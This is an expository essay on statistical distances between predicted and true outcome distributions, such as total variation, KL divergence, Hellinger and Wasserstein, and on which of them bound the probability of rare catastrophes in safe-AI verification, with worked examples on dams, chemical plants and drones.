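# Which distance between predicted and true outcome distributions matters for safety

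## What it means for a prediction to be close enough

A statistical distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Statisticians use such distances to test whether data fit a theory, to decide when a simulation has run long enough, and to compare forecasts. In safety work, one distribution is usually a model's prediction of what an action will lead to, and the other is the true distribution of outcomes. If the two are close, a plan that is safe according to the model is also safe in fact, but only for some kinds of distance and some meanings of "safe".

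A decision-maker chooses an action, and then an outcome occurs. Outcomes follow the true distribution P, which nobody knows. The decision-maker has only a model's predicted distribution Q. An event A is a set of outcomes, such as those in which the dam overflows this year, and P(A) and Q(A) are its true and predicted probabilities. A loss L assigns each outcome a number for how bad it is, and the expected losses E_P[L] and E_Q[L] are the averages of L under P and Q. A catastrophe is an event so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

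Several proposals for safe AI involve bounding the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and issues either a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The verifier relies on a world model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, so the bound applies to Q(A), the predicted probability of a violation. Bounding P(A), the true probability, also requires some assurance that Q is close to P. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) requires only that harm be a yes-or-no event, and looks for conservative bounds on its probability under the true theory of the world.

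### Four guarantees

An additive guarantee limits the difference between the two probabilities of an event:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ ε

If ε is one percentage point, a predicted 30% chance of rain means the true chance is between 29% and 31%, which is accurate enough for planning a wedding. For rare events, this kind of bound can be nearly useless. If the model predicts a one-in-a-million chance of an event, the true probability may be a thousand times the predicted one even when ε is only 0.1 percentage points.

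A multiplicative guarantee limits the ratio instead:

P(A) ≤ c · Q(A)

If c is 2, an event that the model puts at one in a million has a true probability of at most two in a million. This guarantee is demanding because P(A) must be zero wherever Q(A) is zero, so it fails for every c if the model rules out even one possible event. It is also one-sided, so a model can overstate the danger without violating it.

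Both kinds turn up in one current safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that training pushes towards a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a prior and the data together warrant. Their accuracy assumption is additive: as training goes on, the predictor and the posterior differ by more than a shrinking margin on an ever smaller share of queries. Their guardrail, however, withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by some threshold or more, and for rare events a difference in log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose the posterior puts the harm from releasing an answer at one in a thousand and the predictor puts it at one in a million. The error is 0.001 in probability and 6.9 in log-odds. (If the predictor errs by the same factor about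 the harm from staying silent, the two errors cancel.)

Bengio and colleagues also define a test for overconfidence at a level ρ. A predicted probability of harm fails if it is below ρ/2 while the posterior probability is above ρ. The prediction just described fails only for ρ between two in a million and one in a thousand. The argument covers every such level with unlimited training, but with finite training someone has to check that the margin is small enough for the harm in question. The test and the argument both concern closeness to the posterior, which they acknowledge can be wrong about P.

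A guarantee on expected loss limits the gap between two averages:

|E_P[L] − E_Q[L]| ≤ δ

The additive guarantee is a special case of this, in which the loss is 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise. For other losses, δ depends on how large the loss can get, and losses with no upper limit raise further difficulties.

The last guarantee concerns the choice itself. Regret is the expected loss of the chosen action minus that of the best available action, both under the true distribution. Let â be the action that looks best under Q and a* the action that is best under P. If the gap in expected loss is at most δ for every action, then

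E_P[L | â] ≤ E_Q[L | â] + δ ≤ E_Q[L | a*] + δ ≤ E_P[L | a*] + 2δ

The outer steps use the limit δ, and the middle step holds because â minimises the predicted loss. Regret is therefore at most 2δ. *Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) gives a bound of this form for decision-makers who optimise under one distribution but incur their losses under another.

The derivation uses only two actions, but nobody knows in advance which two, so δ has to hold for every action. Bounding the average error over actions is not enough, because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of research on the safety of learned world models. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

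Low regret does not require accurate prediction. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, considers a traveller choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost varies with conditions. If the variable cost rises by 5 only in conditions where that route was already the worse choice, the distribution of costs changes a great deal, but the traveller's best choice in each condition stays the same. Low regret also does not rule out disaster, since even the best available action may carry an intolerable risk.

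### Two families of distance

Most of the common distances belong to one of two families. An integral probability metric starts from a set F of functions on the outcomes and takes the largest gap between their averages:

d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| for any f in F

An f-divergence starts from the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome x. It applies a convex function f to the ratio, with f(1) = 0, and averages the results under Q:

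D_f(P‖Q) = sum over x of Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x))

For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

| Distance | Definition | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | Largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) for any event A; equally, half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q | Both. F holds all functions with values between 0 and 1; f(t) is half the absolute value of t − 1 |
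| KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) | Sum of P ln(P/Q) | f-divergence, f(t) = t ln t |
| Squared Hellinger distance, H² | Sum of (√P − √Q)² | f-divergence, f(t) = (√t − 1)² |
| Chi-squared, χ² | Sum of (P − Q)²/Q | f-divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)² |
| Rényi divergence of order α | ln(sum of P^α · Q^(1−α)) divided by α − 1 | Neither, though for α above 1 it is an increasing function of an f-divergence |
| Likelihood-ratio bound, c | Largest value of P/Q | Neither; ln c is the limit of the Rényi divergence as α grows |
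| Wasserstein distance, W | Least average distance that probability must move to turn Q into P | Integral probability metric; F holds all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance |
| Kolmogorov distance | Largest gap between the probabilities of "at most t", for any threshold t | Integral probability metric; F holds one yes-or-no function per threshold |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Largest gap in averages over functions of limited size, where a chosen measure of similarity between outcomes (a kernel) fixes what counts as size | Integral probability metric |

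A forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is how much higher the model's log loss is, on average, than that of a forecaster who knew the true distribution P. The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that total variation is the only nontrivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence. The only other distance in both families is zero when the two distributions are equal and infinite otherwise. KL divergence is a φ-divergence and Wasserstein distance is an integral probability metric, so a result about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

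The members of F are candidate losses, so choosing an integral probability metric means choosing which losses to check. If F contains a single loss, the distance is the error in that loss's expected value. If F contains every function, the distance is infinite unless the prediction is perfect. Useful choices lie in between. The distance can also limit the error for some losses outside F. *Integral Probability Metrics*, a set of lecture notes from 2025, gives the rule that if L is k times a member of F, the error in its expected value is at most k times the distance. Adding a constant to L doesn't change that error. The distance also limits the error for losses built by adding or subtracting members of F. For example, a loss that is 1 between two thresholds and 0 elsewhere is the difference of two of the functions that define the Kolmogorov distance, so the error in its expected value is at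 most twice that distance. Some losses cannot be built from F in these ways, and the distance may give no useful limit for them.

In a pricing problem from Besbes and colleagues, a small Wasserstein error can eliminate all revenue. A seller sets a price, and a customer buys if the item is worth at least that much to them. Suppose the model predicts that every customer values the item at exactly 10, so the seller charges 10, but every customer actually values it at 9.99. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 and revenue is zero. Revenue as a function of the customer's valuation jumps at the price, so it can't be written as a sum of multiples of the functions in F, which change gradually. Besbes and colleagues find that if the seller chooses the best price for a nearby distribution instead of the true one, worst-case regret stays of the order of the highest possible valuation, however small the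 Wasserstein error. When the error is small in total variation, regret shrinks in proportion to it.

An f-divergence depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on the loss each one causes, so swapping the labels "spilled coffee" and "collapsed bridge" leaves its value unchanged. Wasserstein distance also depends on the distance between outcomes, which somebody has to choose.

### One misjudged catastrophe

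In the simplest case, an action has two possible outcomes, a catastrophe and an ordinary day. The model gives the catastrophe a probability of one in a million, but the true probability is one in a thousand. If an operator takes the action a thousand times and the outcomes are independent, the model predicts a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the true chance is 37%.

| Distance | Value |
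|---|---|
| Total variation | about 0.001 |
| KL(P‖Q) | about 0.0059 nats |
| KL(Q‖P) | about 0.0010 nats |
| Chi-squared | about 1.0 |
| Largest ratio P/Q | 1,000 |
| Wasserstein, catastrophe 1 unit from an ordinary day | about 0.001 |
| Wasserstein, catastrophe 1,000,000 units away | about 999 |

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

This model is excellent by total variation, but by the largest ratio, it underestimates the catastrophe's probability by a factor of a thousand. KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, by the catastrophe's true probability, 0.001, which gives 0.0069. The ordinary outcome contributes −0.0010, so the total is about 0.0059. A rare event therefore adds little to KL divergence even when the model badly misjudges it. Chi-squared is about 1 because it divides the squared error by the model's tiny probability for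 the catastrophe.

The two Wasserstein figures compare the same pair of distributions and differ only in how they measure the distance between outcomes. One uses the difference in loss, where an ordinary day has a loss of 0 and the catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000. The model predicts an expected loss of 1, but the true expected loss is 1,000, which gives the 999 in the table.

If the two probabilities are swapped, the model predicts one in a thousand when the true probability is one in a million, so it overestimates the risk instead of underestimating it. Total variation and both Wasserstein distances stay the same, but KL(P‖Q) falls to 0.0010, chi-squared to 0.0010, and the largest ratio P/Q to 1.001. The two errors are very different for anyone worried about unexpected catastrophes, but a symmetric distance gives them the same value.

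### How the distances limit one another

*On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) charts the known inequalities between ten distances. The most useful inequalities appear below, with values from the running example, where the catastrophe lies 1,000,000 units away. D is the largest distance between any two outcomes and d is the smallest.

| Inequality | In the running example |
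|---|---|
| H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H | 0.00047 ≤ 0.0010 ≤ 0.031 |
| 2·TV² ≤ KL(P‖Q) | 0.0000020 ≤ 0.0059 |
| H² ≤ KL(P‖Q) | 0.00094 ≤ 0.0059 |
| KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + χ²) | 0.0059 ≤ 0.69 |
| TV ≤ ½·√χ² | 0.0010 ≤ 0.50 |
| d·TV ≤ W ≤ D·TV | 999 ≤ 999 ≤ 999 |

1 + χ² is the average of P/Q under P, so it cannot exceed c, the largest value of that ratio. Hence KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln c, and if c is near 1, then chi-squared, KL divergence, Hellinger distance and total variation are all small.

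The bounds in this chain mostly do not hold in reverse. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that neither total variation nor Hellinger distance bounds KL divergence in general, though Hellinger distance does when the ratios P/Q have a known upper bound. In an example from Gibbs and Su, the true distribution P is uniform over n outcomes, and the model's prediction Q is uniform over all but one of them. Total variation is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but KL(P‖Q) and the largest ratio are infinite because Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

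Wasserstein distance and total variation can each be close to zero when the other is not. If the model predicts 0 with certainty and the true outcome is always a tiny ε, the Wasserstein distance is ε and the total variation is 1, its maximum. Gibbs and Su cite an example of the opposite case from the mathematician Richard Dudley, in which the model still predicts 0 with certainty but the true outcome has a 1/n chance of being n and is otherwise 0. As n grows, total variation shrinks towards zero while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. The inequality W ≤ D·TV still holds, where D is the width of the range of outcomes, but D grows as fast as total variation shrinks, and if the range is unbounded the inequality gives no finite bound on W.

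KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can rank two models in opposite orders. *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) notes that, for general distributions, the relation between KL divergence and the Wasserstein-2 distance, a version that averages squared distances, is neither one-to-one nor monotonic. For example, a model that predicts a length of exactly 3.00 metres when the truth is exactly 3.01 has an infinite KL divergence but a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. The complacent model of the running example, with the catastrophe 1,000,000 units away, has a KL divergence of 0.0059 and a Wasserstein distance of 999.

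## Total variation and the same error margin for every event

If total variation is at most ε, the additive guarantee holds for every event at once, because total variation is defined as the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all events A. Computing it by checking every event is impractical, since forty possible outcomes make more than a trillion events. But we can find the event with the largest gap directly, using a short argument.

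### The worst event and the worst loss

Suppose a model predicts the coming year at a chemical plant.

| Outcome | Predicted, Q | True, P | Difference, P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Minor spill | 7% | 6% | −1 point |
| Fire | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
| Explosion | 1% | 2% | +1 point |

Let S be the set of outcomes that the model underestimates, in this case fire and explosion. For any event A, the gap P(A) − Q(A) is the sum of the differences for the outcomes in A. Removing the outcomes outside S takes away only terms that are negative or zero, and adding the rest of S brings in only positive ones. Hence

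P(A) − Q(A) ≤ P(S) − Q(S)

"Fire or explosion" has a true probability of 6% and a predicted probability of 3%, so the model doesn't underestimate any event by more than three percentage points. It doesn't overestimate any event by more than that either, because P and Q both add up to 1 and the positive and negative differences cancel. Total variation is therefore 0.03, which is the size of the error on S. Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, proved that an event with the largest error also exists when each outcome is an infinite sequence produced by a random process with finitely many states.

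The same argument works for losses. If L lies between 0 and B, then

E_P[L] − E_Q[L] = sum over x of L(x) · (P(x) − Q(x)) ≤ B · (P(S) − Q(S)) = B · TV

The inequality holds because the positive differences have weights of at most B and the negative ones at least 0. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the error in expected loss is at most εB. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the case B = 1.

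If an explosion at the plant costs $10 million, a fire $4 million and a spill $100,000, the true expected loss is $366,000 and the predicted one is $187,000. The gap is $179,000, well below the limit of $300,000. The gap would reach the limit if a fire cost as much as an explosion and a spill cost nothing. If TV is at most ε for every available action, the regret from choosing the action that looks best under Q is at most 2εB.

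### Telling the truth from the prediction

Total variation also measures how well someone could tell P from Q by looking at a single outcome. A referee tosses a fair coin and draws the outcome from P on heads and from Q on tails. A tester who knows both distributions sees the outcome and guesses which one it came from. If the tester guesses P whenever the outcome is in S, the chance of being right is

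½ · P(S) + ½ · (1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½ · TV

For the chemical plant, that is 51.5%. No other rule does better, because every rule amounts to choosing the set of outcomes on which to guess P, and no set has a larger gap than S. Canonne (2024) proves in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* that this remains true if the tester uses random numbers.

The result applies to one draw, and total variation can grow as draws accumulate. The complacent model from the previous section assigns a probability of one in a million to a catastrophe whose true probability is one in a thousand. A tester guessing whether the draws came from the model or the true distribution is right 50.05% of the time after one draw and about 82% after a thousand.

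Another way to understand the distance is to ask how often a simulator's output could match the true outcome. Draw a true outcome X and a simulated outcome Y together, in any way that leaves X with distribution P and Y with distribution Q. Probabilists call this a coupling. If X is in A and Y is not, the two must differ, so

P(A) − Q(A) ≤ Pr(X in A, Y not in A) ≤ Pr(X ≠ Y)

This holds for every event, so X and Y differ with probability at least TV. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) notes that every pair of distributions has an optimal coupling, in which X and Y differ with exactly that probability. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) describes how to construct one so that, for each outcome x, X and Y both equal x with probability min{P(x), Q(x)}. For the plant, these minima add up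 to 97%. In the other 3% of draws, X is a fire or an explosion while Y is a minor spill or a year without incident.

A model within ε of the true distribution in total variation is as good as a perfect simulator that fails with probability ε. Total variation does not limit how bad the outcome is when the simulator fails, and at this plant every failure is a serious accident that the simulator missed.

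### Events that nobody named

The best argument for total variation is that nobody can list every harm in advance. If the total variation distance is at most ε, the predicted and true probabilities of every event differ by at most ε, including events nobody has thought of yet. Chen and Kiefer point out a use in model checking, where engineers compute the probability that a random system violates some requirement. If two systems are close in total variation, computing this probability for one may be enough to bound it for the other.

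The guarantee also holds after any further processing of the outcomes. Suppose an operator has a classifier or a panel of experts label each outcome harmful or harmless. The probability of "harmful" under P is within ε of its probability under Q, even if the labelling is partly random, provided that the chance of each label depends only on the outcome. Canonne similarly notes that any algorithm works nearly as well on data from a source close to the desired one as on data from the desired source itself.

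"Every event" means every event that can be described using the chosen outcomes, so those outcomes have to be detailed enough to include the harm. If the plant's real problem turns out to be slow groundwater contamination, a distance computed from the four outcomes in the table gives no information about it.

Some descriptions cover the whole future, such as the hypothesis "all ravens are black", which no finite number of observations can confirm. Leike considers a predictor that must judge such hypotheses as it receives an endless sequence of observations. In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if a predictor gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, the total variation between its updated forecast of the entire future and the true distribution almost surely goes to zero as observations accumulate.

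The condition is hard to meet even for a coin of unknown bias. No single predictor's distribution over the entire future approaches the true one in total variation for every possible bias. Predicting only the next few tosses is easier, and a simple rule based on the frequency of heads so far eventually does it well whatever the bias.

### Events rarer than the margin

If the model's distribution Q gives an event A a probability of zero, a total variation distance of ε still allows A a true probability of up to ε. With ε = 0.001, for example, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The distance alone gives no tighter limit, because moving ε of probability from outcomes outside A to A produces a distribution at distance ε from Q under which A is more probable by exactly ε.

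| Predicted probability | Lowest true probability | Highest true probability | Highest true ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 1.003 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0 | 0.1001% | 1,001 |

To certify that a catastrophe has a true probability of at most one in a million, a developer needs an ε of at most one in a million minus the probability the model gives the catastrophe. This holds whether the developer gets ε from samples or from the log loss through Pinsker's inequality.

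Cryptographers face the same limit. They often prove a system secure by showing that an attacker who breaks it would also break an idealised version, whose outputs have a slightly different distribution. Bai, Lepoint and colleagues explain in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (2017) that this argument works only if the total variation between the two distributions is smaller than every success probability the proof has to handle. They used Rényi divergence instead, which was small enough in their applications when total variation was not.

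One of their examples is a pair of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres c apart. For small c, the total variation between them is about 0.4c. Suppose a river's highest level each year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, and a model gets everything right except the centre. To keep total variation to at most one in a million, the model's centre has to be within about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre of the true one.

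That is much stricter than this kind of error requires. If the true centre is one centimetre higher than predicted, a flood that the model puts at one in a million has a true probability of about 1.05 in a million. The model is very accurate in the tail, but the total variation is 0.004, which guarantees only that the flood's true probability is at most about 4,000 in a million.

A small error margin can also allow a harm that is spread over many people. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, asks whether total variation could define privacy for a system that publishes statistics about n people. Under this definition, changing one person's record could shift the output distribution by at most δ. Suppose the system publishes a randomly chosen person's full record half the time. Each person's record appears with probability 1/(2n), so with a thousand people the system meets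 the definition at δ = 0.0005, even though it exposes someone in about half of its runs.

A smaller δ does not fix the rule, because changing all n records one after another would then shift the output distribution by at most ½ in total, so the output would be unrelated to the data at least half the time. Vadhan's preferred definition limits a ratio of probabilities instead. A common relaxation of it brings back a tiny additive allowance, which Vadhan interprets as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure. The ε in a total variation guarantee should be read the same way.

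### Harmless models at the maximum distance

Total variation can also be very large when the prediction has no important error. Suppose a model predicts that the water level behind a dam, in millimetres above a mark, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. In truth, the level is equally likely to be 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 1,000.5. Total variation is 1, because the level has a predicted probability of 1 of being a whole number of millimetres and a true probability of 0. But the probability that the level exceeds 900 mm is 10% according to the model and 10.1% in truth, and no other threshold gives a larger gap.

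An engineer could round both levels down to whole millimetres before comparing them. The two distributions would then be identical, so total variation would be 0. The guarantee would cover "at least 900 mm" but not "above 900 mm", since 900 and 900.5 become the same outcome. More generally, whoever does the rounding has to decide which details cannot matter, and so gives up some protection against harms nobody thought of.

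In an example from Chen and Kiefer, two random processes each emit an endless sequence of the letters a and b. After an even number of b's, one process is more likely to emit another b and the other is more likely to emit an a. Either can produce any sequence, but over an infinite run their frequencies almost surely differ. An event defined by those frequencies can therefore have probability 1 under one process and 0 under the other, so total variation is 1.

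Chen and Kiefer show that if a finite-state machine can check a property of infinite sequences, and that property holds with probability 1 for one of their two processes, then it also holds with probability 1 for the other. One such property, in a system that emits faults and alarms, is "an alarm eventually follows every fault". An engineer who needed only properties of this kind to hold with probability 1 could use either process as a model of the other.

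### Whether strictness makes total variation safe

Total variation is equally strict about every event, which is a problem even if safety work should prefer a distance that is too strict. A defender of total variation might accept the objections above and still argue for that preference, because rejecting a good model wastes money while accepting a bad one can kill people. Two models of a delivery drone's next flight illustrate the problem.

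| | On time | Late | Fatal crash | TV from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Model that exaggerates delays | 85% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Model that overlooks crashes | 90.0999% | 9.9% | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

A regulator who required a total variation of at most 0.01 would reject the model that gets the crash rate exactly right and accept the one that understates it a thousandfold. A limit of 0.002 would lead to the same two decisions. Total variation counts an error of 0.001 the same whether it concerns late parcels or deaths, and models can usually make larger errors about common events than about rare ones.

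The defence succeeds if ε is smaller than the probability of catastrophe that the regulator will tolerate. Requiring a total variation of at most one in a million would rule out the second model and every other model that seriously understates the risk of a crash. But developers would then have to predict the punctuality rate to within one in a million too. Few could meet that standard, and raising ε to help them would widen the error margin for fatal crashes by as much as the margin for late parcels. A weighted total variation can treat the two differently, but someone has to decide in advance which outcomes get extra weight.

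## KL divergence, Hellinger distance and what a low log loss promises

Developers usually train a model to reduce log loss, and rarely to reduce total variation. KL(P‖Q) is the model's excess log loss, so ordinary training moves the model towards any guarantee that follows from a small KL divergence.

### Excess log loss

Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% and a model says 20%. Its log loss is 1.61 on rainy days and 0.22 on dry ones, which averages 0.639. A forecaster who said 30% would average 0.611. The difference, 0.028 nats, is KL(P‖Q). In general,

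E_P[−ln Q] = E_P[−ln P] + KL(P‖Q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of P, the log loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs. The model does not affect this term, so any reduction in average log loss reduces KL divergence by the same amount. Picking the model with the lowest average log loss on the data is the classical method of maximum likelihood, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Training a language model to predict the next word or word fragment is an example of this method.

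A developer can estimate the left side from test data but cannot split it into its two parts, because the entropy of P is unknown. A log loss of 0.639 could come from a nearly perfect forecast of something very uncertain or from a poor forecast of something nearly certain. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that the log loss is still an upper limit on KL divergence. This holds for discrete outcomes, because their entropy is never negative. The limit is usually very loose.

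*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains KL divergence in terms of money. A gambler who knows P bets repeatedly against a bookmaker whose odds follow Q, and splits each stake to make the money grow as fast as possible. The logarithm of the gambler's money grows by KL(P‖Q) per bet on average. When KL(P‖Q) is 0.01 nats, doubling the money takes about 70 bets.

### From log loss to total variation

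Two inequalities turn a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

*On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter upper bound on total variation than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and a looser one beyond that. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's bound is 0.071 and Bretagnolle–Huber's is 0.100. At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound reaches 1, which holds for any two distributions, while Bretagnolle–Huber's is 0.93. A bound of 0.93 is too weak to certify safety, so Pinsker's inequality is the relevant one here.

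The weakness of Pinsker's inequality is that it bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. To guarantee a total variation of at most one in a million this way, a model's KL divergence must be at most two in a trillion.

### The limit for a single event

For a rare event, the same KL divergence supports a much better limit than Pinsker's. Let p and q be the true and predicted probabilities of an event A, and let kl(p, q) be the KL divergence when the only outcomes are "A" and "not A":

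kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The full divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(P‖Q) = kl(p, q) + p · (KL within A) + (1 − p) · (KL outside A)

"KL within A" compares what P and Q predict given that A happens, and "KL outside A" compares them given that it doesn't. Neither can be negative, so

kl(p, q) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives limits of this kind for many distances and proves that they are the best obtainable by comparing P and Q through a single event. The limit is exact when the model's only mistake is the probability it assigns to A.

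Suppose the predicted probability q is one in a million and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats. At p = 0.0016, the two terms of kl(p, q) are 0.0118 and −0.0016, which sum to slightly more than 0.01, so the true probability p is at most just under 0.0016. Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker bound of about 0.07.

Nobody has to solve an equation to use this. Liu and colleagues give an equivalent form that holds for any positive number s:

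p ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1 + q(e^s − 1))) / s

Every choice of s gives a valid limit, and s = 7 gives 0.0016 here.

Pinsker's inequality is so much weaker because it bounds the log loss for every event as if the event's probability were ½. For fixed q, kl(p, q) and its slope in p are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative in p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4. Hence kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², and applying this to the event with the largest gap gives Pinsker's inequality. But the second derivative is 4 only at p = ½. At p = 0.001 it is about 1,000, so an error of a given size adds far more log loss there than Pinsker's inequality implies. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to sharpen both Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

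The table shows the highest true probability that a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows.

| Predicted probability | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.82% |
| One in a million | 7.1% | 0.16% |
| One in a billion | 7.1% | 0.08% |

Between the last two rows, the prediction falls by a factor of a thousand but the limit only halves, because it depends on the logarithm of q. Predicting an even smaller risk therefore gives little extra reassurance unless the KL divergence falls too. To guarantee that a risk predicted at one in a million is really at most two in a million, the KL divergence has to be at most 0.00000039 nats. This is very strict, though nearly 200,000 times looser than the requirement from Pinsker's inequality.

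### Omitted and invented catastrophes

KL divergence changes if P and Q are swapped, and the two versions treat missed dangers very differently. Suppose a catastrophe occurs 1% of the time but the model gives it zero probability, and the model is right about everything else. Or suppose instead that the model gives a 1% probability to a catastrophe that can't happen.

| | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
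| Model omits a real 1% catastrophe | infinite | 0.010 |
| Model invents a false 1% catastrophe | 0.010 | infinite |

The finite entries are all −ln 0.99, since the two distributions differ by a factor of 0.99 on every ordinary outcome.

Omitting a real catastrophe is the dangerous error. An invented catastrophe makes the user too cautious. They may reject a safe, useful action, or even choose a somewhat risky one instead, but if the model is otherwise right, they never take on more risk than it predicted.

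Ordinary training penalises the dangerous error more heavily, because the outcomes in the data come from P. KL(Q‖P) averages over the outcomes the model predicts, so a catastrophe it never predicts barely affects the result. If q is one in a million and KL(Q‖P) is 0.01 nats, the corresponding limit from Liu and colleagues allows a true probability of about 1%. That is six times the earlier figure for KL(P‖Q), and a smaller q does not reduce it.

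The infinite penalty is less protective than it looks because it applies only when the model gives a possible outcome a probability of exactly zero. If the model gives the real 1% catastrophe a probability of one in a trillion instead, KL(P‖Q) drops from infinity to 0.22 nats. At one in a million, it is 0.08. Neural networks usually compute probabilities with a formula that never produces an exact zero, so their omissions tend to receive small, finite penalties like these.

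Simpler models do produce exact zeros. Chen and colleagues consider a model that predicts a yes-or-no event by its frequency in past data. If the event has a true probability of one in a thousand and the data contain a thousand cases, there is a 37% chance that it never appears. In that case, the model gives it a probability of zero, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

Developers can guard against this by mixing the prediction with a small share of a much broader one. If the broad distribution gets 1% of the weight, no outcome's probability falls by more than 1% of its original value, so log loss rises by at most about 0.01 nats. If the broad distribution gives the catastrophe a 10% chance, the mixture gives it at least a 0.1% chance. Someone still has to think of the catastrophe, or at least describe outcomes in enough detail to include it.

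### Hellinger distance and small risks

Squared Hellinger distance, H², is never more than KL(P‖Q), so a low excess log loss keeps it small too. It also never exceeds 2, so one omitted outcome cannot make it infinite. However, H² is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish the omitted catastrophe from the invented one, and it is about 0.010 for both. According to *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026), KL divergence is within a constant multiple of H² if and only if the part of KL divergence from outcomes with P/Q above 4 is also within a constant multiple of H². KL divergence can therefore be much larger than H² only if the model seriously underestimates the probability of some outcome.

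*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a guarantee for any loss L between 0 and 1:

E_P[L] ≤ 3 · E_Q[L] + 4 · H²

For a single event, the argument starts from

p − q = (√p − √q)(√p + √q)

The first factor is at most H and the second is at most √(2(p + q)), so the error is at most H · √(2(p + q)), which shrinks as p and q shrink. A product is at most half the sum of the squares of its factors, so the error is also at most (p + q)/2 + H². Rearranging gives p ≤ 3q + 2H², which is slightly better than the published constant of 4. The result extends from events to losses because the average of L equals the probability that L exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

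A tighter version appears in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026):

√E_P[L] ≤ √E_Q[L] + H

Suppose the predicted risk is one in a million and H² is 0.0001. If that is all a developer knows, total variation could be as high as H, which is 0.01, so the additive guarantee allows a true risk of 1%. The Hellinger bound with constants 3 and 4 allows 0.04%, and the tighter Hellinger bound allows 0.012%. When the predicted risk is small, the Hellinger margin is roughly proportional to the excess log loss, while the margin from total variation is proportional to its square root.

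If the developer knows the total variation itself, Hellinger distance may not help. When all the error is on one rare event, as with the complacent model from the first section, H² and total variation are almost equal. Hellinger distance helps when the errors are on common outcomes. For example, the drone model that exaggerated delays has a total variation of 0.05 but an H² of only 0.0058. It correctly predicts a crash risk of 0.1%. Given only the total variation, the true risk could be as high as 5.1%, while the tighter Hellinger bound limits it to 1.2%.

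The advantage grows over many predictions. Suppose a predictor starts with 1,000 candidate models, one of which is true, and averages their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. However many predictions it makes, its total log loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that, with 99.9% probability, the squared Hellinger distances of all its predictions then add up to at most 6.9 + 2 ln 1,000, or 20.7.

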